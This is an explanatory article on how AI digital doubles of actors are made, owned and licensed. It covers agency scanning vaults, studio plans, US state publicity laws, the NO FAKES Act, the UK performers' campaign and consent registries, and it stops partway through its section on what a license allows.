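# Licensing digital doubles of Hollywood actors

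## What was announced in November 2026 and the terms it uses

A digital double is an AI copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. A producer can use one to put an actor into a film scene, advertisement or video game that the actor never performed in. The actor can license the double, which means letting someone else use it within stated limits while keeping ownership. Hollywood's dispute over such copies escalated in 2023, when SAG-AFTRA, the union of US screen actors and broadcast performers, went on strike and made protection against AI copies one of its central demands.

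A major talent agency reportedly announced a scheme for licensing digital doubles on 9 November 2026, but neither the announcement nor its terms have been confirmed. Similar deals do exist. *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a TechCrunch report, describes an actor who licensed a copy of his or her face to a startup that makes microdramas, which are serials told in very short episodes for phones. The startup trains a generative model on the actor's appearance and uses it to produce episodes without the actor on set. The company can then make a lot of material quickly and cheaply, and the actor earns money without shooting days. The summary gives neither the fee nor the length of the license, so readers can't judge whether the actor got a good deal. The practice is already widespread in China, though gen-ai.news adds that audiences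 elsewhere have not yet shown much interest in it.

Agencies have also prepared for this market. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of the largest in Hollywood, has offered to scan its clients since 2023, Good Morning America reported. Alexandra Shannon of CAA told the program that a client could then appear in games such as *Call of Duty* or *Fortnite*, or lend a persona to a chatbot that speaks several languages. Shannon thinks buyers should not expect a discount for using the digital copy, because the value lies in the person. CAA's earlier project is not evidence that it is the agency in the November report.

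### What David Ellison told investors

Another event of 9 November, Skydance's third-quarter earnings call, is much better documented. On an earnings call, executives explain a company's results to investors. The speaker was David Ellison, who runs Skydance with his co-chief executive, Ynon Kreiz. Skydance now includes Paramount and Warner Bros. *Over 30 Movies, a $40 Billion Content Spend and So Much Debt* (Cheng, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) covered the pair's first presentation of the merged business in October. *Paramount Swings to $73 Million Profit in Q3* (Manfredi, 2026) reported Paramount's profit for the quarter.

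Ellison said of film and television production that "AI really has the potential to be the biggest creative unlock in modern history." *AI Slop War* (Strange, 2026) and GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become* both quote the remark. He attached no date or film to the claim. He compared AI to the computer-generated imagery and digital compositing (layering separate images into one shot) that made *Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2* possible in the early 1990s, and he found it hard to imagine that AI would matter less.

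Ellison also called AI "a tool for artists" that "will never be a replacement for them", as GamesRadar+ reported. He expected a lasting premium for handcrafted storytelling in a world of "AI slop", the common term for low-grade machine-made content. Skydance was developing its own tools, which were still at an early stage, and Ellison expected them to make content easier to produce and speed up projects. He argued that smaller budgets would let studios risk more original films. He also described gains unrelated to filming, such as higher productivity in every department and better search on the company's streaming services.

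Ellison had already promoted AI in October, when he talked of using it to test 15 to 20 versions of a film. Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison's AI Plan*, considered this in light of the company's debt of about $80 billion and expected the changes to start in the back office. Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, gave a higher figure for the debt and reported a plan to cut annual costs by $6 billion. The debt gives the company a strong reason to want cheaper production, whatever it thinks of AI as art.

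In the remarks that Strange and GamesRadar+ quote, Ellison did not mention talent agencies or the licensing of actors' faces or voices. The date is therefore the only known link between the earnings call and the reported scheme.

It is also unclear how his promise about artists applies to digital doubles. A licensed double could fit the promise, because the performer agrees to it and is paid. But it can also take the place of a day's acting, which looks more like replacement. Strange took Ellison to mean cheaper special effects rather than fewer actors, and added that this would calm many people in Hollywood if it proved to be the real intent. GamesRadar+ thought it unclear how far Skydance would use AI in its projects. Performers also can't enforce a belief that an executive states on an earnings call. They need a contract to have enforceable terms, and three kinds of organization are involved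 in these contracts.

### The agency, the studio and the union

A talent agency finds roles for performers, negotiates their pay and conditions with producers, and takes a percentage of their earnings as commission. It may pursue that commission even after a client has left. International Business Times UK's *Justin Baldoni's Former Agency WME Reportedly Seeks Six Figures* (2026) says WME reportedly wants a mid-to-high six-figure commission on a former client's earnings from the film *It Ends With Us*. With digital doubles, agents negotiate over the use of a copy as well as the performer's time. Nick Coffman, who handles film business affairs at CAA, discussed the legal side of such deals at ATF, a television market in Singapore. Prensario's *ATF 2026* (2026) sums up the subject as consent, control, compensation and limits. Agencies also lobby. *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES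 Act* (Galindo, 2026) reports that Lourd, CAA's chief executive, called for federal protection against unauthorized AI replicas while lawmakers debated the act and its effect on free speech. Agencies have a commercial interest in such protection, since few buyers will pay for a face that anyone may copy for free.

A studio finances films and series, hires the people who make them, and distributes the result. The plans that Cheng and colleagues covered included more than 30 films and $40 billion of spending on content. The buyer of a license to a digital double is usually a studio, which wants the right to put the copy on screen. The studio may also make the copy, for example by scanning an actor during a shoot, in which case it holds the files as well as the camera footage. Companies other than Hollywood studios can also buy licenses, as the microdrama startup did, and so can game publishers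 and advertisers.

An actors' union negotiates minimum pay and working conditions with producers for performers as a group, and an agent can then try to get an individual client better terms. A producer that agrees to be bound by a union contract becomes a signatory. Unions write different contracts for different kinds of production. SAG-AFTRA's Verticals Agreement, for instance, covers microdramas, which producers shoot in the upright format of a phone screen. Patton (2026), in *How SAG-AFTRA Is Dragging Hollywood Into the Vertical Microdrama Boom*, found that the agreement had helped low-budget producers hire union performers. In Britain, the performers' union Equity won collective AI protections for film and television in November 2026, according to Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*. Because the protections are collective, a performer with little bargaining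 power gets the same protection as a star. But a union contract binds only the producers who have accepted it. Against everyone else, a performer has to rely on the law or a private agreement, which is one reason unions also campaign for legislation.

### Digital double, digital replica and synthetic performer

"Digital double" is the everyday term for the copy. Union contracts and statutes use "digital replica" and attach conditions that determine who owes what to whom. SAG-AFTRA's contracts recognize two types. A producer makes an employment-based digital replica with the performer's participation while employing that performer on a production. An independently created digital replica also shows an identifiable performer, but its maker uses existing material, such as old films or recordings, and does not employ the performer to make it, so the performer may not know about it unless someone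 asks for permission.

An actor who sits for a scan has not agreed to every scene a studio could generate from it. The 2026 film and television contract treats capturing a face, using the replica and dubbing as separate matters, according to Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* (2026).

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that does not copy any identifiable person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, created by the London studio Particle6. Unlike Norwood, older digital characters usually relied on a human performer. The University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* explains that computer effects turned an actor's captured movements into a creature, and a cartoon had an actor's voice.

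People still have a grievance about synthetic performers. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) reports SAG-AFTRA's objection that Norwood's makers trained the character on professional performers' work without permission or payment. The union has also warned signatories that they must give notice and bargain if they use a synthetic performer. Lawmakers also use the term. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* describes a California law, backed by SAG-AFTRA, that requires advertisements to disclose their use of synthetic performers.

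A hypothetical example shows how the three terms differ. A studio hires an actor to play a ship's captain and scans her during the shoot. Months later the director wants one more shot of the captain, and the studio generates it from the scan. The figure in that shot is a digital double of the actor and, under the union contract, an employment-based digital replica. Then a second signatory studio, which has never hired her, builds a copy of her from her old films and gives it a part in a comedy. That copy is also a digital double, but under the contract it is an independently created digital replica.

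Meanwhile, a fan posts a homemade clip online in which a digital double of her sings. The fan has signed no union contract, so the term "digital replica" has legal force here only if a statute applies. The second studio puts a waiter in the background of its comedy whose face is not that of any real person. The waiter is a synthetic performer, so the studio has no actor to license him from.

If viewers recognize a particular actor in the waiter, he has that actor's likeness, meaning the features by which the public knows a person, and is no longer synthetic in the sense above. The actor might then invoke the right of publicity, which exists mostly under US state law and lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness.

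Real films can be harder to classify. *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a Netflix film directed by David Fincher, stars Brad Pitt in person. Reviewers spent weeks going through the trailer frame by frame for signs of AI before Fincher confirmed that he had used it in the film. Strange (2026), in *Did David Fincher’s AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint*, declined to look for such signs, because people mistake ordinary flaws in films for AI and because AI video will soon leave no visible trace. A performance is still the actor's if the filmmaker uses AI to retouch it, but the figure in a generated scene that the actor never played is a digital double. The two can look identical on screen, which makes all these definitions hard to apply in practice, and outsiders have to rely on what the filmmakers disclose.

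The stated limits of a "license" may also be very wide. *Clone Wars* (Murphy, 2026), a lawyer's presentation on digital replicas in advertising, includes a sample clause that Murphy calls a "moonshot". It gives the client an unlimited right to use the performer's name, likeness, voice and persona, with any alterations the client chooses, "in perpetuity throughout the universe". Lawyers ask for such terms when the client does not yet know what it wants. A performer who signs nominally keeps ownership but can refuse very little.

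## How a digital double is made and who owns it

A performer who licenses a digital double is licensing a set of computer files. Several people and companies usually work on those files, and each may have a claim to a different part. Following a double from the first photograph to the finished shot makes these claims easier to sort out.

### Capturing the performer

The established method starts with photogrammetry, which reconstructs a three-dimensional shape from overlapping photographs. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Actors?*, published during the 2023 strike, describes a booth where hundreds of cameras surround the performer and take thousands of pictures of the face, while a voice from outside suggests expressions, phrases and emotions. One actor, whom a game company scanned in 2022, compared the experience to being inside an MRI machine. Scanning the body requires a larger rig.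 Leads need longer sessions than extras because a lead's double will have to speak and show emotion.

Photographs record how a performer looks but capture little of how she moves, so studios also use motion capture, in which equipment records her body's movements as she acts out scenes. She records her voice separately. Before 2026, SAG-AFTRA's contract already required producers to give at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, according to the union's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas*.

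A company can now make a digital double without scanning the actor. Vladimir Galat of the Scan Truck, a mobile scanning business, told Scientific American that a generative model can train on existing photographs and footage, even of someone who has died. OpenAI's video tool Sora later let people upload a video of a person and place that person in generated scenes, the Los Angeles Times reported. An actor with a long career has therefore already supplied the material for a double, whether or not she wants one. Some American microdrama actors say they have seen AI versions of themselves in shows they never acted in, according to Tech Brew.

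### Turning recordings into a double

Software builds a 3D model of the face by using the position of each camera and the overlap between pictures to work out where every point lies. Effects artists then attach the model to a virtual skeleton, a step called rigging, so that moving the jawbone also moves the skin around it. They can pose the finished model, light it and film it from any angle. They can also correct it precisely, but the work is slow and expensive.

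A voice model is software trained on recordings of one person until it reproduces that person's tone, accent and rhythm. It can read new text aloud in that voice, or convert another speaker's recording into it while keeping that speaker's timing and emphasis. The training recordings need to be clean and varied, since a model trained only on calm speech has little basis for producing a scream.

To make a digital double with generative video, a company usually takes a general model already trained on a great deal of video and trains it further on pictures of one performer. Smith (2025) reported in *Rare look at how Hollywood is already harnessing AI* that the director Eliza McNitt did this for her short film *Ancestra*. McNitt thought it unethical to film a newborn, so she trained a version of Google's Veo 3 on her own baby pictures and used it to generate the child.

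This kind of model stores the performer's appearance across its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a separate figure. An artist therefore can't open the file and reshape the nose, and removing one person from the model later is hard.

### Driving the double or generating it

Once the double exists, an actor can control it by performing. A 3D model follows the actor's captured movements, while face replacement software lays the double's face over footage of the actor. Smith describes a Billy Joel music video that put the singer's younger face on a body double. The effects company Deep Voodoo, which the creators of *South Park* founded in 2020, can show the altered face live, so actors can adjust their performance to it. It did this to make actors look younger in the television series *Before*.

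With this method, the performer has little to do after the capture, but a second actor must convincingly imitate the performer's movements. Digital Domain, which worked on *Avengers: Endgame*, considered that actor essential in 2023. Its technology chief, Hanno Basse, said the nuances of a human performance helped a double to cross the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human. Deep Voodoo's chief executive now says AI has closed that gap, though his company sells the technology. Doubles also worked best when the new shot resembled the original material. The effects supervisor Chris MacLean gave the example of an extra scanned in nineteenth-century costume, whom artists would struggle to put in a space suit. Generative software has probably made that job easier since then.

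The alternative is to type instructions and let the model generate the figure, its movements and the setting together. In 2023 the researcher Jeong Joon Park said that no model was close to producing a complete photorealistic scene from scratch. That was no longer true by early 2026. Cullins (2026), in *Identity Is the New Piracy. Will You Get Paid For Your Likeness?*, reported that millions of people had watched a fistfight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise generated with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

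Generation needs nothing more from the performer after training, but the result is hard to direct. An instruction such as "she hesitates before answering" doesn't specify how long the pause lasts or how her eyes move, so the model determines both. The director can ask for another version, but it may change things that were already right. The model also has to fill in whatever the training pictures don't show. If they never show an actor weeping, the output will be based on how other people weep, and it may be convincing without being anything she would have done.

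Clip length was also a problem in late 2025. The Veo 3 demonstration that Smith saw produced eight-second clips, so a longer scene meant joining several and keeping the face consistent between them. Smith wrote then that well-known actors were not yet letting their clones give whole screen performances. A year later, the microdrama startup that gen-ai.news described was making episodes this way, though very short episodes are an easier test than a feature film.

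### What CAA records and stores

The CAAvault, the scanning service that CAA opened in 2023, is the best-documented case of an agency making doubles for its own clients. It uses two large globes of cameras, lights and screens. A session takes about three hours, according to Smith, and captures the client's movement, range of emotion and vocal inflection. CAA calls part of this "4D" capture, meaning that it records a three-dimensional shape as it changes over time. In December 2026, Prensario reported, citing Nick Coffman of CAA, that the service is free to clients and takes up to 800 photographs a second of the face and whole body.

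The AI company Veritone joined as technical launch partner in 2024. Broadcast reported that Veritone's job was to take in, organize and store the files, using a product called Digital Media Hub. Each client gets a personal vault for storing and sharing the files, according to Televisual's *Veritone ties with Creative Artists on theCAAvault*. It is unclear whether Veritone still does this work. Prensario's report on the service does not mention the company.

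CAA's position on ownership has stayed the same. Broadcast reported in 2024 that all scans taken at the vault belong to the talent, and Coffman said in 2026 that artists own their digital assets. Some clients want the scans to defend against deepfakes or plan their estates. Others use them to make deals, and Coffman named the actor Terry Crews as someone who actively earns money from his image.

In 2024, CAA's Alexandra Shannon said she expected the law to take time to catch up, and presented the vault as a way for clients to own their digital identity in the meantime (Royle and Pringle, 2024, *Dead artists will able ‘to continue reaching fans for generations to come’*). She later compared the vault to a bank. Shannon argued that if a performer owns proper scans and a company avoids dealing with her, the performer has a stronger case that the company is infringing her rights. That seems reasonable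 against a company that could have bought a license and chose not to. But the scans can't stop anyone from building a double out of old films, as Galat described.

### How WME differs

WME, CAA's rival, decided against building a vault. "We're not a technology company," its head of digital strategy, Chris Jacquemin, told TheWrap. The agency relies on partnerships with AI companies, audits of its clients' business deals and lobbying for legislation. WME's website lists the partners as Vermillio and Loti.

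TheWrap described this as outsourcing the capture and storage that CAA arranges for its clients. But the work Cullins reports Loti doing in 2026 is mostly policing. The company detects deepfakes and sends up to tens of thousands of takedown requests a day, and it is preparing for licensing and royalties to become automatic. Vermillio, a Chicago company with about 50 employees, has helped hundreds of stars protect their names and likenesses, according to The Ankler. A WME client may therefore be well protected against fakes but lack the kind of scan that a CAA client can take to a game publisher.

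The two agencies are more alike than Jacquemin's remark suggests. CAA brought in Veritone for storage and also works with Loti. The main difference is that CAA runs its own capture facility. WME has focused more on what other companies' models produce. According to the Los Angeles Times, when OpenAI updated Sora in 2025, Jacquemin notified the company that all WME clients were opting out, even where the owners of their films and shows had not.

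### The scans, the model, the footage and the performance

CAA says it gives its clients ownership of their scans. In US copyright law, the rights in a photograph normally belong first to the photographer or the photographer's employer, so the person in the picture needs an agreement to get them. A studio that scans an actor during a shoot has no obvious reason to give the actor ownership. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin on its earlier contract refers to the employer's rights in a replica and describes the actor's consent as a condition of using them. The union compares this to reusing a film clip. The producer owns the clip but needs the actor's agreement, and usually has to pay, before putting it in another film.

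The model is a separate file from the scans. Its builder contributes engineering and computing power, and often starts from a general model that someone else owns. McNitt supplied the baby pictures for *Ancestra*, for example, but Google owned the underlying model.

The company that makes the footage usually owns it, as in ordinary filmmaking, and the performer may have little say over it. In 2024, Adam Coy, a New York actor, licensed his face and voice to a company called MCM for one year. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his double claimed to come from the future and announced disasters, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). The contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so the videos did not breach it. When a one-year license ends, the company also does not necessarily have to remove the videos it made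 during that year.

The performance that drives the double comes from the actor whose movements or voice the double follows, who may not be the person on screen. The producer who hires that actor will normally own the recording.

A performer can also sell their image rights, which gives up far more than a license does. The TikTok creator Khaby Lame, who has more than 160 million followers, sold his for creating AI doubles, according to the European Commission's *Khaby Lame sells his image rights to create AI-powered digital twins* (2026). After such a sale, the performer may no longer own even their likeness.

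### Two hard cases for "the talent owns it"

Suppose a CAA client licenses her scans to a game publisher for two years, and the publisher trains a video model on them. When the license ends, she still owns the scans, but she doesn't automatically own the model, which the publisher built and which runs without them. Her contract or right of publicity may let her forbid further use of her face, but the publisher would still have the working double on its computers. She couldn't take the model to another buyer unless the license gave her a copy, and even then she might need permission from the owner of the general model it was built on.

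A performer who takes back her scans leaves behind whatever the licensee has made from them, so the comparison to withdrawing money from a bank doesn't fit well. According to The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*, lawyers have given a similar warning about Chinese platforms that rent out faces for AI dramas, saying that a face's owner loses control of it once it enters the marketplace. Even careful consent may not prevent disputes. As Coffman's interviewer at ATF pointed out, James Earl Jones agreed to a deal for the voice of Darth Vader and his family approved, yet it still caused controversy after his death in 2024.

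When an unnamed actor performs as the double, ownership of the performance is a separate question from ownership of the face. Bruce Willis allowed the company Deepcake to put his face over a Russian actor's in an advertisement for the telecom company Megafon. Reports that Willis had sold his face outright were false, according to Plansky in *The Age of the Digital Celebrity is Here*. Willis could control the use of his face, but the gestures and timing came from the Russian actor, and viewers would have credited them to Willis. In such a case, the famous actor doesn't own the whole performance, and the actor who gave it may have nothing beyond his fee and whatever his contract promised.

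The game actor who sat in the scanning booth was in a similar position. He made the faces, recorded the lines and acted out many of the scenes, but the studio then altered his double to look like a villain, so players see his acting but not his face. A right that depends on the public recognizing him would help him little, so his protection has to come from his contract. CAA also counts credit among its principles, which helps the client whose face is on screen, but the performer underneath may have no agent in the negotiation.

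### Stolen files and deletion

A performer whose scans are stolen can't change her face the way she could change a password. The risk is greater because the files must last for decades to serve an estate. The Academy Digital Preservation Forum's *File Systems and the Cloud for Digital Archival of Motion Picture Assets* (2025) lists dangers to stored film data in general, including failing media, disasters at the storage site, intruders and accidental access. Archives guard against loss by keeping copies in several places and moving them to new formats as old ones become obsolete. But each extra copy can also be stolen, and each licensee that receives the scans adds more computers to protect.

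A leak of a star's scans may give a thief less than it seems, since anyone can already train a model on her films. The thief would mainly gain what films rarely provide, such as her exact body shape and a full range of expressions under even light. A little-known actor has more to lose from a leak, because the scans may be the only good material for copying that person.

Deleting a performer's scans works well if nobody has used them yet, provided the backups are deleted too. Deleting scans after a model has been trained on them doesn't change the model, so the company has to delete that as well. This is fairly simple if the company made a separate version for one performer, because the general model underneath still works without it. It is much harder if a developer included her pictures in the general model's training data. The thorough remedy is to retrain the model without them, which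 can be extremely expensive. A cheaper approach, machine unlearning, alters an existing model to suppress what it learned from particular data, but it is difficult to prove that the face is gone and won't reappear in response to an unusual request.

Developers can also block requests for a person's face. ByteDance, for example, added general guardrails to Seedance after Hollywood objected. A block applies only to the developer's own service and doesn't change the model's weights, so someone who copies the model can run it elsewhere without the block. Deleting a model doesn't remove the videos it has already produced, and anyone who saved them can use them to train another model.

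## Legal rights over a face and a voice

CAA promises its clients that they own their scans, but owning the files doesn't give anyone a right over the face in them. Neither does copyright, which protects works that someone has created and recorded, such as films and photographs. An actor's face isn't such a work, so a studio that owns the copyright in a film doesn't own its star's face.

Actors usually can't claim copyright in their film performances. A producer paid Cindy Lee Garcia $500 for a small part, then dubbed over her lines and put the footage into *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video that brought her death threats. In 2015 a US federal appeals court rejected her claim to a separate copyright in her few seconds on screen and would not order YouTube to take the video down.

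An actor mainly licenses the right to object, which in the United States usually means the right of publicity. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which covers living people, prohibits knowingly using a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. Courts there have gone further than the statute. After Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired a sound-alike, and in 1988 a federal appeals court held that she could sue over the imitation. An advertiser who clones a famous voice today would have trouble arguing that its case is different.

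Actors' rights over their likeness are harder to enforce against films, because the First Amendment protects storytelling about real people. In 2018 a California court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claim against the makers of *Feud*, a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her without her permission. But in 2013 a federal appeals court had let the college quarterback Sam Keller sue Electronic Arts over a football game with an avatar closely modeled on him. The court thought the game had added too little to his likeness, since it showed him playing football, which he was known for. A digital double in a drama shares features with both cases. The game looks like the closer comparison when the double does the actor's own job, but a producer could reasonably argue that *Feud* is closer.

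An actor's rights can also depend on the state, because there is no federal right of publicity and state laws "vary dramatically", according to *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable. In 2012, a federal appeals court treated Marilyn Monroe as a New Yorker at her death. New York did not recognize a right of publicity for the dead at the time, so her estate had no right to enforce. California law would have given it one.

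### Is a license worth paying for?

If anyone can copy an actor cheaply and lawfully, a license may be worth very little. In an invented example, a producer can build a double from old films for $20,000, with a 10% chance that the actor will sue and win $500,000. The legal risk costs the producer $50,000 on average, so it makes sense to pay up to $70,000 for a license that includes a finished double. If the law allows the copy, that risk disappears and the producer should pay at most $20,000.

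The calculation leaves out several reasons to ask permission anyway, including the risks of damaging a company's reputation and losing actors for future work. Scarlett Johansson turned down OpenAI's request to use her voice, and the company then released a chatbot voice that many people thought sounded like her. OpenAI pulled the voice after her lawyers got in touch, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). OpenAI said it had hired a different actress, and no court ever decided whether Johansson had a claim. Nicolas Cage has said he probably won't work with Amazon again, citing its "AI-friendly" approach. Such refusals matter to a studio that needs stars for its next film, but not to an anonymous account that doesn't work with actors.

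Insurance has a similar effect. Film producers usually buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy, and distributors commonly require it. Insurers expect producers to have written releases from recognizable people, so a producer who can't show one for the lead actor's face may struggle to get the film distributed, even with a good legal argument. This matters much less for a clip that somebody posts online without insurance or a distributor.

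Union rules also apply, regardless of what state law allows. A company that has signed the union contract generally needs a performer's consent to use an independently created digital replica, and has to bargain over payment.

So the pessimistic argument is weak when a major studio wants a star, but much stronger when an overseas microdrama company has copied a little-known actor. That company may have no union contract or insurer, and the actor may not be able to afford a lawsuit in another country.

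### State laws on replicas

California and New York have both passed laws about what a performer can sign away. California's, section 927 of the Labor Code, has applied to new performances since January 2025. It makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable if three things are all true:

- The term allows a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
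- The performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union contract that deals with them.

New York adopted nearly the same test, also from January 2025.

These laws protect fewer people than they might seem to, because all three conditions must hold. A performer whose lawyer negotiated the deal can still sign a vague and very broad license, as long as the contract states its terms clearly. The California statute refers to legal counsel, so an agent's involvement doesn't meet that condition by itself. Neither law helps against a stranger who builds a double from old films, because there is no contract to strike down.

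California has separate rules for dead performers. Under a 2024 amendment to section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, anyone who puts a dead performer's digital replica into a film or sound recording needs prior consent from whoever controls the rights. The protection lasts 70 years after death, and damages start at $10,000. The exceptions include news, satire, parody, and documentary or biographical works, so a filmmaker could put a dead star's replica into a film about that star's life without consent.

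In 2021 New York created a right over a dead person's face and voice that lasts 40 years after death. At first, a producer could avoid liability for a replica by adding a conspicuous disclaimer. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill requiring consent from the heirs or executors.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), in force since July 2024, goes furthest in protecting voices. It protects a voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, whether it is real or simulated. Most publicity laws apply only to the person who uses the likeness, but Tennessee's also covers anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. That could include a website offering a clone of one singer, but probably not a general video model. Record companies can also sue on behalf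 of artists under exclusive contract to them.

New York's law on synthetic performers took effect in June 2026. Advertisers who know that an ad contains one must disclose it conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is trivial for a national campaign. An ad for a film is exempt if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the film.

### The NO FAKES Act

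The proposed NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the US Copyright Office had already recommended a federal law covering everyone, famous or not, because existing laws offered too little redress.

Sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026. *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously to the full Senate on 18 June. Congress had still not passed it by 21 November, when CAA's Bryan Lourd argued in *The New York Times* that lawmakers should extend the existing principles of copyright and licensing to AI (Galindo). He argued on behalf of everyday creators as well as performers.

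The bill would make online platforms responsible for much of the enforcement. A person would notify a platform about an unauthorized replica, and a platform that followed the rules would be protected from liability. US copyright law already handles pirated videos in roughly this way. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints.

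Free-speech objections are mostly about these provisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the 2025 version, warned that it would build a new system of censorship. A platform risks a large penalty for leaving a replica up and very little for removing a lawful parody, so it will remove too much. The foundation added that automated filters can't reliably recognize satire or commentary. It also objected that the bill would threaten developers of general-purpose tools and make it easier to unmask anonymous speakers. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that a few senators raised First Amendment problems in committee but believed they could resolve them before a full Senate vote.

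The bill's exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody would help a comedian who ends up in court, but a platform deciding thousands of complaints a day has little reason to study each joke. The critics are persuasive on this point. Their objection is weaker against the part of the bill that matters most for licensing, because an actor could sue a studio over an unauthorized double in a commercial film without any platform monitoring its users. Congress could in principle create the right with a much narrower takedown system.

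The bill would also affect licenses that performers grant willingly. The 2025 version limited a living adult's license to ten years and required a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, with an exception for union contracts. An advertising clause that runs "in perpetuity throughout the universe" would meet neither requirement.

### Britain and the actors' letter

British performers have even less to license, because the UK has no general right of publicity. Celebrities have sometimes relied on passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers about a connection with someone else. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 after a radio station altered a photograph to show him holding a radio with the station's name on it. But he had to show a false endorsement, and a film that openly labels its double as an AI copy might not mislead anyone. Data protection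 law gives people rights over their biometric data, but Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times* finds that it offers no clear basis for stopping someone from making or selling a replica.

In late November 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman, Cate Blanchett and thousands of others signed an open letter, organized by Equity, to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. The online petition had 5,000 signatures by 25 November, according to Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, and *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) reported more than 6,000 by the end of the month.

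The signatories want everyone, including politicians and the public, to have "personality rights" over their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. They mention sexualized videos of women and political deepfakes as well as performers' lost income. Equity's own proposal would also give professional performers a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). This would give British actors rights much closer to those Californians already have, and naming mannerisms and movements might also protect performers whose acting animates someone else's face.

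The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" is overstated. UK law already bans making or sharing fake intimate images without consent. John Enser of the law firm CMS told reporters that someone who uses an actor's voice for a deepfake has probably infringed intellectual property, though a film studio may own it instead of the actor. He agreed that performers have no direct protection against replicas and would need a new law to get it.

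The government has not clearly answered the letter. Its culture department said it would look at how to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and promised to begin a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year. In March, in a statement published by UK Parliament, it had used almost the same words about innovation and promised the consultation for the summer, but none took place then. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary culture committee, asked ministers for a consultation date in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

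Ministers agreed with a House of Lords committee that the law on imitating faces and voices is outdated, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. But a consultation only collects views, and a new right would still need legislation afterward. On 2 December the government opened a call for evidence on online image abuse. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) describes it as a response to degrading and misogynistic behavior, which is a different problem from licensing.

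### Enforcing permission without a court

Some performers can already get a copy removed without suing. In *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency*, YouTube announced in late 2024 that actors and athletes would test a tool that finds AI-generated videos showing their faces. Performers can then ask for the videos to be removed through YouTube's privacy complaint process. YouTube extended the tool to many ordinary creators in 2025.

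Getting a video removed through YouTube's tool is much faster than a lawsuit, and it works in places where the law is weak. However, YouTube decides under its own rules, which it can change, and it may leave up a parody. The tool covers only YouTube, so a performer who gets a video removed there may find it on another site the same day.

A consent registry is meant to control the use of a likeness before anyone generates a video. RSL Media, a nonprofit that Blanchett co-founded, launched in May 2026 with a scheme for recording permissions in a form that AI systems can read. People can mark each use of their identity, creative works, characters and trademarks as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. An AI company would check the registry before generating a person's face, and "allowed with terms" would mean that a license is for sale. The permission applies to a person's likeness wherever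 it appears, whereas the older web standard that RSL Media built on applied only to content at a particular web address.

RSL Media planned to open the free registry in June. On 24 June, Euronews' *Hollywood stars oppose AI* (2026) reported that Blanchett and Javier Bardem had launched a free tool that lets artists decide whether AI may use their image. This is very likely the same registry, since the co-founder, month, price and purpose match.

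No law requires AI companies to consult the registry. Venable expects responsible companies to do so to protect their reputations, while others can ignore it. A registered refusal could still be useful evidence in a lawsuit, because the company would find it harder to claim that it didn't know the performer's wishes. If the NO FAKES Act passed, ignoring the registry might help show that a company had knowingly disregarded a federal right.

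Venable also sees a risk for performers with little bargaining power. A company could refuse to hire an actor who hasn't marked broad AI uses as allowed. The registry would then record a permission that the actor gave only to get the job, and the next company to look up the entry couldn't tell that from reading it.

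## What a license for a digital double allows

An AI company that finds an actor's face marked "allowed with terms" in a consent registry knows only that a license is for sale. The license is a contract that has to specify who may use the double, for what and for how long. Performers get into trouble when the other side treats their agreement as broader than it was.

### What counts as consent

A performer consents to the use of a digital double by voluntarily agreeing, beforehand, that a particular company may use it in a way the two sides have described. An actor who learns of a scene only after the studio has generated it hasn't consented to it, even if she likes the result. An actor also can't consent to a use that nobody has described to her, because she has nothing definite to agree to.

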